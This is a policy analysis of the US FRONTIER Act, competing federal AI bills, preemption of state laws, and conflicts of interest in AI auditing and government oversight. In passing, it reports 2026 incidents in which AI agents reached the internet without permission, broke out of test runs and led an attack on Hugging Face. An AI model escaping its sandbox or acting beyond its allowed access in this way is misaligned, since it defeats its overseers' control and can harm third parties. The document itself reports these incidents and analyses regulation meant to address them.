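The main federal bill began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft also covered matters such as workforce training and international standards. On 23 July they introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes it as the core of the draft without the sections meant to win extra votes. The shorter bill omits the draft's protection for whistleblowers.

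The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would sort companies into three tiers. A company would enter the lowest tier when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The higher tiers depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Each higher tier adds to the duties of the one below.

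Suppose the bill has been law for several years, and a fictional company, Tamarack, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years it has earned $40 million and spent $900 million on AI, which puts it in the lowest tier. When it releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessment of catastrophic risk carried out under a safety framework. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

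Tamarack must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If lives are in imminent danger, it must alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Unlike California's law, the bill counts a loss of control even when nobody is hurt. The July attack would probably have qualified. The 72 hours might have started in late May, when an OpenAI team learned that agents had reached the internet without permission. Anthropic discovered its earliest breach on 24 July and would have had until 27 July to report it. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and Anthropic could have argued that a misconfigured test wasn't one.

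Two years later, Tamarack's three-year totals are $600 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending. It is now a large frontier developer, and it has 90 days to do three things:

- publish a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security
- hire an outside auditor to check each year whether it follows the framework
- register with the Commerce Department, naming its main owners and paying a fee.

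Tamarack may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. The department cannot refuse a company that files the form truthfully and pays, so this requirement is weaker than a licence. Tamarack must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models at least every three months, unless it agrees on another schedule with the department. This duty would cover unreleased systems like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

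Once Tamarack's totals reach $6 billion and $12 billion, it is a very large developer and must hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, the annual outside auditor checks whether Tamarack kept to its framework, while the IVO judges whether its safety practices are good enough. Tamarack pays the IVO, so a conflict of interest could keep the IVO from judging impartially.

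The IVO must report at least every six months. If it reports on 1 June that Tamarack's monitoring is inadequate, the Commerce Department and Tamarack receive the report at the same time. By 15 June Tamarack must explain what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 1 July Tamarack must send the department its formal response and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report.

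The bill does not plainly require a company to make the repairs. It penalises a company that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access or fails to respond, but a company that responds on time and changes little has arguably complied. Regulations under the bill must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make the repairs compulsory. But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, so it may refer to corrections by the IVOs themselves. Much of the pressure to make repairs would have to come from publicity and the threat of an emergency order.

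Penalties for breaking these reporting and assessment duties reach $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. Tamarack earns about $5.5 million a day, so a single continuing violation could cost it 18% of its daily revenue. A missing registration costs only $10,000 a day. State attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports can also sue, but a federal suit over the same violation suspends theirs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted a similar mechanism in the June draft. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could use such a mechanism to take over a state's case and settle cheaply.

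### Gaps in the tiers and the safety standard

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised and spent $12 billion but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and its main duty would be to report incidents. It is odd to exempt such a laboratory from those requirements, because several of the worst risks come from internal use.

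Read literally, the standard that an IVO applies would also let a developer skip precautions that are worth their cost. A model meets the bill's standard if there is enough mitigation that its "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion and its expected catastrophic damage is $1 billion. The benefits already outweigh the risk, so the developer can skip the $20 million precaution from the earlier example, even though it would prevent $100 million of expected damage and leave society $80 million better off. An IVO could still recommend the precaution, but it could not say that the model failed the standard without it. A better test would be whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

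Timing is another weakness. The first frameworks and annual audits are due a year after the bill becomes law. But very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If the department were slow or hostile, the IVO requirement, which is the most demanding part of the bill, might never take effect. Registration fees would pay only for the registration system, and the bill appropriates no money for the new office's other work.

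### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If Tamarack's IVO concluded that a model posed such a risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 14 September. Normally Tamarack would first get to argue its case and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too imminent. Tamarack has until 24 September to request a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 24 October, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on 29 October at the latest. Before then the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only if the Secretary makes a new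 finding.

A court can review the final order, but it generally cannot review a provisional one except on a constitutional claim. The government could therefore halt a company's main product for more than six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. That is a serious power to give one official, but it is hard to see how an emergency power could work if a company could suspend it immediately by going to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, nearly twice Tamarack's average daily revenue, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

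An order would normally cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting together with them, but not others who had already downloaded open weights.

The bill would also make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the government could not have used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on that ground. It would have had to use Section 8 and state its reasons, and the restrictions would have expired unless it renewed them. But the government could still have cited a different ground, such as ordinary export policy. The directive gave Anthropic no specifics, so a court might have struggled to decide which ground was the real one.

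### What would happen to state laws

Preemption changed more than any other part of the plan between June and November, and the draft, the bill and Trahan's later outline are easy to confuse. The June draft contained a three-year freeze, but the bill as introduced does not. At the December debate that Keith reports, Fiefia attributed the freeze to the FRONTIER Act and criticised it, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

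| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Would a stricter state rule survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium that the Senate removed, July 2025 | AI laws generally, for ten years | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on how developers build models, for three years | No |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | New obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date | No |
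| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Yes |

The June freeze met strong opposition. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the freeze in court to challenge state protections. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding the states (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

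The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no time limit. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. Utah's HB 286 would have lost its requirements for a safety plan and incident reports, but its requirement for a child protection plan would probably have survived.

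The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 might survive, or it could mean any duty beyond those in the federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the sponsors clearly intend the bill to reach existing laws. But a court would start with the text, and a state would have a reasonable argument that its existing law survives.

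If the sponsors' reading is right, state duties would end before the federal ones began. The section on state laws has no delayed start, while federal frameworks are not due for a year and the department has 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would be an easy amendment, and leaving the gap open seems to serve no public interest.

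The bill leaves a more lasting gap for models below the compute threshold. The federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size from state rules in the three areas. The Under Secretary can raise the threshold but cannot lower it. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be capable of helping build a weapon, no state could require a safety report from its developer, and this bill would not let the Commerce Department require one either. Congress would have to pass another law. This is a serious flaw because developers can now improve a model a great deal without using more training compute.

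The sponsors argue that a single standard would give companies clear rules without slowing them down. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), both linked the bill to American leadership or competitiveness, and Trahan praised its "single, clear national standard". A national rule would also cover developers in states that have no frontier law. But the bill's minimum standards would depend on one federal office, and a future administration could weaken them while the states remained barred from acting. ARI concluded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the July text was better than the draft but still needed major revision.

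On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with a federal floor. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

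A federal floor answers the complaint that Washington would weaken state protections, but it requires deciding which rule is stronger. If the federal rule requires reports within 72 hours for four kinds of incident, and a state allows 15 days but covers ten kinds, neither rule is clearly stronger. The outline's supporters need a workable test for such cases, or judges will have to invent one. The industry would also still have to follow the strictest state, which it hoped preemption would prevent.

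### The rival bills

The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a company to stop using a model but would not expressly require the company to build the means of stopping it. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would address that omission by requiring the Department of Homeland Security to write rules on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

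The Kill Switch Act identifies powerful systems by training cost instead of the number of operations. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers a system if the computing for its training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model would have no sales from the previous year, so it could fall outside the rules in its first months, when people know least about how it behaves, unless the bill treated it as part of an older system. Companies would have 15 days to report covered incidents. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

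Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8. A shutdown order from Homeland Security on that ground might therefore be unenforceable, and a company would have good reason to challenge it during an emergency. One added sentence could fix the conflict, but the sponsors would have to agree which department was in charge.

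Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have outlined a third approach. Their SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An outside body would check the companies' work. The bill resembles the FRONTIER Act but would leave stricter state laws in force. Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, so the case for state authority has some Republican support. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text in November. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a different measure with the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead a process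 for testing models.

None of these House proposals would go as far as the pre-release testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act that would direct NIST to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. Crowell & Moring says the bill is about using agents securely, so it would have limited effect on how frontier developers test models before release.

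The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most restrictive of the bills. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a federal safety agency. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without permission. Current models already show some of both abilities, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on whether a system had to meet every criterion or only some. This bill best fits the race argument's description of regulation, because it would stop American developers while leaving Chinese ones free to continue. The other bills mostly require reports, audits and the ability to intervene.

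### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that they will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new majority takes over in January 2027. Current bills that have not become law by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Lieu wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Trahan was rewriting it for a House that would be friendlier to state laws.

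The election makes Congress much less likely to bar states from setting stricter AI rules than the federal ones. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that did so. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set minimum federal standards that states could exceed. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, has won a House seat.

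Democrats still do not have the votes to pass a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted on the override, Democrats would be 31 votes short of the 290 needed in the House and 11 short of the 67 needed in the Senate. Trump might sign the bill, especially after the incidents of 2026, but his administration has asked for a minimally burdensome national standard and opposed a modest bill in Utah. He has little obvious reason to approve a law that lets California set stricter rules.

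If Congress deadlocks, state laws would still regulate frontier developers. SB 53 would stay in force, the RAISE Act would take effect in January, and more states could follow. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Georgia. The prospect of more state laws gives companies a reason to negotiate, because each new one reduces the extra burden a federal floor would add. The White House could also accept a floor in return for concessions, such as limits on who can sue. CCIA has not said whether it would accept that bargain.

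## Whose conflicts of interest affect AI oversight?

All of these laws and bills rely on somebody's judgment. A developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release, an auditor decides whether the developer has kept its promises, and under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to halt a model. A conflict of interest exists when a person or body that should judge impartially stands to gain from one outcome. It does not prove misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company could still decide its case fairly, but nobody else could be sure of that, so the law usually requires the judge to step aside regardless of motive. Conflicts of interest in AI are easy to document, but it is much harder to find evidence that they have changed a decision.

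### Developers that test their own models

A developer that delays a model loses sales. If a company expects a new model to earn $50 million a week, four weeks of extra testing cost it $200 million. The managers who weigh that cost against the testers' doubts often own shares in the company. Supporters of self-testing reasonably reply that nobody knows the model better than its developer, and that an accident would damage the developer's reputation. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", AP reports. His adviser David Sacks takes a similar view in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), saying that concern about AI is "becoming a panic".

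The break-ins of 2026 do not settle whether commercial interests weaken AI companies' oversight of their own systems. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue. Commercial pressure could explain that decision, but so could a belief that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic searched for unreported breaches and published what it found, which a company guided only by short-term profit probably would not have done.

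Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study in which Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one credit rating agency. One team rated complicated bundles of debt and was close to the agency's business side, while the other monitored the ratings. The second team's judgments were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Keeping judgments separate from the people who win business therefore seems to help, even within one company. An AI developer could separate its safety testers from its product managers, though its chief executive would still make the final decision on release.

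### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Outside auditors remove that problem only if they are independent. The best causal evidence comes from an experiment by Duflo and colleagues in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

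The system already had sensible safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

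The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for two years. The reform changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
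3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they matched the engineers' results. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and suspiciously many fell just below it. The reform cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The result held when researchers compared each firm with itself, using the firms that worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). The same auditors therefore reported more truthfully when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations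 (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, a flat fee without surprise checks would leave room for bribes, and checks without a lottery would still let an auditor win business by being known as lenient.

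### How far the trial carries over to AI

The paper cautions that its findings may not apply to other industries, but the basic incentive probably does. Suppose an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed under the FRONTIER Act makes $60 million a year in profit, $20 million of it from one developer. If a harsh report would lower its chance of keeping that client by 50 percentage points, leniency is worth an expected $10 million next year. If the IVO would lose its licence, and so the whole $60 million, when a lenient report was exposed, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above about 17%. A 20% chance of a reliable second assessment would be just enough to deter leniency, but waiting for a catastrophe to expose the report would not, because catastrophes are rare.

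The bill already contains parts of a solution. The table compares it with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, reformed system | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer |
| Second measurement | No random checks | A random 20% of readings | At the government's discretion |
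| Penalty or reward for accuracy | Possible loss of certificate | The same, plus a bonus in year two | Possible loss of licence |

The second measurement is the most promising entry. The U.S. House bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", and another licensed IVO could carry it out. That is close to the surprise visits in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum rate and does not require random selection, so the Under Secretary could comply without ever ordering an extra assessment.

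The licensing rules also give an IVO a reason to put its doubts in writing. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs. But victims of a catastrophe generally could not sue it. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

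Pollution is much easier to check than safety, because an engineer can measure sulphur dioxide again, whereas two honest experts can disagree about whether a company's precautions are adequate. Second assessments would work best on narrower questions that have right answers, such as whether a model reached the internet during a test. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. If an outside team had rechecked a random 20% of the runs, it would have had about a 74% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74). A company that wanted to hide such runs would have been taking a serious risk, provided the checkers could recognise a break-in.

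A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat's trial drew on 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, but very few organisations could assess a frontier model today. If there were only two IVOs, a developer would have an even chance of drawing the one it preferred.

The fall in pollution may be the result least likely to carry over to AI. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants, so an accurate reading could lead to a severe penalty. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly require a developer to make the repairs an IVO recommends. Honest reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

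### Officials with money in the industry

A federal criminal statute bars executive-branch officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Three exceptions have each mattered for AI policy: the government can waive the rule, it does not cover the finances of adult children, and it does not apply to the President.

Sacks, a venture capitalist, relied on waivers while serving as the White House's AI and crypto czar. He was a special government employee, a temporary position limited to 130 days' work a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) explains that such employees have looser ethics rules because their work is meant to be brief. A White House memorandum of 5 March 2025, quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, cleared him to work on general policy for digital assets despite his holdings. The stated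 reason was that these were a small part of his total assets, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. This test is strange because it lets richer officials keep larger stakes. A 2% holding is $20,000 for someone worth $1 million and $20 million for someone worth $1 billion.

That memorandum did not cover AI, but Sacks faced the same objection over AI. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He also helped shape the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics, called his documents "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics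 had approved his waivers. The crypto memorandum states only that the White House consulted that office and made the decision itself.

None of this shows that Sacks's investments changed his advice. An investor who has backed start-ups for years may sincerely think that regulation hurts them. Steve Bannon, who lobbied against Sacks's policies from the right, said the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgment. The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down* reports that Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, so he kept an official channel for his advice.

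Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's potential conflict of interest involves his adult children. He ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald until he joined the government in February 2025. He was supposed to transfer his stake by May but did so in October, after the administration had given him a waiver, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call to Investigate Commerce Secretary Boosting AI Data Centers*. The stake went to his children, and his sons Brandon and Kyle took over the firm. Its affiliate Newmark, which arranges leases for AI data centres, reported more than $25 billion of data-centre deals in 12 months.

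In November 2026 House Democrats opened an inquiry into Cantor's shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite reports that Lutnick kept the department from restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and ask whether he did so to make money for his family. These allegations come from one party and rest largely on press reports. One of the numbers also looks wrong. The Democrats say Cantor held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares worth over $1.3 billion, or about $370 each, when the Senate confirmed Lutnick, but the shares traded below $150 that month.

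Cantor says it held its Nvidia shares mainly to cover equity swaps, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Export Decision Reportedly Draws Democrats’ Question*. In an equity swap, a firm promises to pass a share's gains and losses to a client, and it can buy the share to cover that promise. The client bears any loss, so if Cantor's account is right, bad news about Nvidia would have cost the family little. The Commerce Department says Lutnick divested and followed his ethics agreement, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026). UA.News' *US Democrats request documents from Cantor Fitzgerald over Nvidia* repeats CNBC's finding that there is no known evidence that Lutnick's sons had inside information.

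Trump has offered a different motive, saying that Lutnick "might have delayed it" because of the risk of a "blowup with China". The department did restrict Megaspeed on 23 November, six days after the Democrats' letter. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records, released that month by a Republican committee chairman, which show that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. The records do not give the reasons for the approvals.

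The criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to the President. Unlike his recent predecessors, Trump has not put his assets in a blind trust, in which a manager invests without telling the owner what the trust holds. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report, which found that Trump has continued to buy and sell stocks in office and that his family's businesses are increasingly tied to AI. Congress could require a blind trust by law, but Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

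### A government that gains from sales

The government as a whole has conflicts too. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if the government received 25%, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The senior Democrats on Congress's two tax-writing committees describe how this works in a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Nvidia brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States for a security review, pays a 25% tariff on entry and then exports them to China. The Democrats call this an apparent export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

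The Treasury would collect $250 million on $1 billion of chip sales, and would lose that money if officials refused the licence on security grounds. That is an unhealthy arrangement for an export-control office. But the money is unlikely to explain much of the decision to allow the sales. The sum is tiny beside federal revenue of about $5 trillion a year, none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Trump's stated reason was that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips.

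Trump's interest in the industry's success is probably a stronger influence. AP reports that he sees AI as an engine for the American stock market. In November, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they had done so by 23 November. Trump could still approve restrictions on Nvidia's sales after taking this personal interest in who led the company.

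The government is also a customer of AI companies. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An agency that depends on a model has a reason to oppose an order to shut that model down. But it also has a reason to insist that the model be secure, and enough buying power to influence developers, so this conflict of interest could promote safety.

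The FRONTIER Act would concentrate these conflicts in the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the IVOs, and could issue or cancel an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. The department also approves chip exports. Congress could reduce the problem by having an independent commission license the IVOs, or at least by requiring the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary.

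### Researchers and advocates with funders

Much of what officials know about AI comes from think tanks and campaign groups, and some of these depend on money from the industry or people close to it. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements warning that the United States was in an AI race with China, and whose chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. On the other side, the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded the think tanks CSET and RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. These facts come from Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

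Readers can discount a source that discloses a conflict of interest, but they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it. A foundation may also fund people because they already agree with it, in which case the money would change how often the public hears their opinions without changing what they believe.

Independent evaluators may be influenced more by their need for access than by money. METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. Evaluators who embarrass a company may not be given access again. This dependence did not stop METR and Redwood from publishing further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in October.

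### Money in elections

The largest political fund linked to a frontier developer opposes strict regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched the fund, a super PAC called Leading the Future, in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million before the 2026 elections to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda", and that Meta had started two super PACs of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures are not final totals, but they suggest that opponents of strict rules began with considerably more money.

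The spending didn't produce the Congress the donors wanted. Democrats who had promised more oversight of technology companies won both chambers. One election is weak evidence of whether such spending works, since voters were also angry about data centres and many other issues. The money may matter more before a vote, when legislators decide whether a bill is worth facing a well-funded opponent in the next primary. That effect is very hard to measure because bills that nobody introduces leave no record.

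Lobbying has a clearer record of success with the White House. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for an order against state AI laws, according to Michigan Public, and Trump signed one in December 2025, though he may have wanted it anyway. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists after the elections, which suggests the company expects influence to depend on who is in power.

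### Who gains from the race argument?

Technology companies have been warning Washington about China for almost a decade. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, told senators that restricting uses such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

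In 2024, the race with China became a standard argument against AI safety laws. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to support every proposal it made, including looser copyright rules for training data.

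Companies with opposing interests cite the race with China to support their preferred policies. Nvidia says America will win by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic says America will win by keeping advanced chips from China. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, cited China in calling for more Pentagon spending on AI and then won large contracts. Since each company uses the race to argue for the policy that would pay it best, citing the race is not enough to justify any of these policies.

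Profiting from the race argument is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute it. Whether the argument is true depends on the size of the lead and the cost of each rule. Transformer's article isn't neutral either. Its author co-wrote the research behind it, and one of her co-authors calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

### Who gains from regulation?

The same suspicion should apply to companies that ask for rules. Critics say Anthropic wants requirements its rivals cannot meet. The current proposals would be an odd way to achieve that, since the FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for the largest developers. Marc Andreessen, who calls differing state laws "a startup killer", also has a financial interest, since his firm makes its money from start-ups.

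Regulatory capture could happen less visibly, without bribery or even lobbying. The bill requires each large developer to explain how its safety framework uses "widely-accepted" national, international and industry approaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published most of the best-known frameworks. If a new office with few experts treats their practices as the standard, those companies will in effect have written the rule, and a newcomer with a better method will have to explain why its method differs.

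Anthropic also gains from rules aimed at others. Tighter export controls hold back its Chinese competitors while reducing Nvidia's sales, and requirements to protect model weights would hurt companies that publish theirs. Those policies may still be right, but Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence that they are. Its support for audits of the largest developers is stronger evidence, because Anthropic would have to pay for the audits and face the consequences of their findings.

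### Which remedies would work?

The simplest improvement to the FRONTIER Act would be to copy the audit reform tested in Gujarat. Each very large developer would pay into a common pool, a public lottery would assign each developer an IVO for a fixed term, and a second IVO would recheck a random share of the work. A hypothetical fee of $30 million a year would be less than 1% of such a developer's AI spending, since the bill's threshold is $10 billion over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year.

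In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and drew the lots, so neither the plants nor the regulator could steer the result. If the Commerce Department ran a pool for IVOs, they would no longer depend on developers, but they would depend on an office with its own conflicts of interest. A public draw and fees fixed by law would leave that office less room for favouritism. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* stresses that Gujarat's regulator took part from the start, and a hostile department in Washington could probably spoil the scheme.

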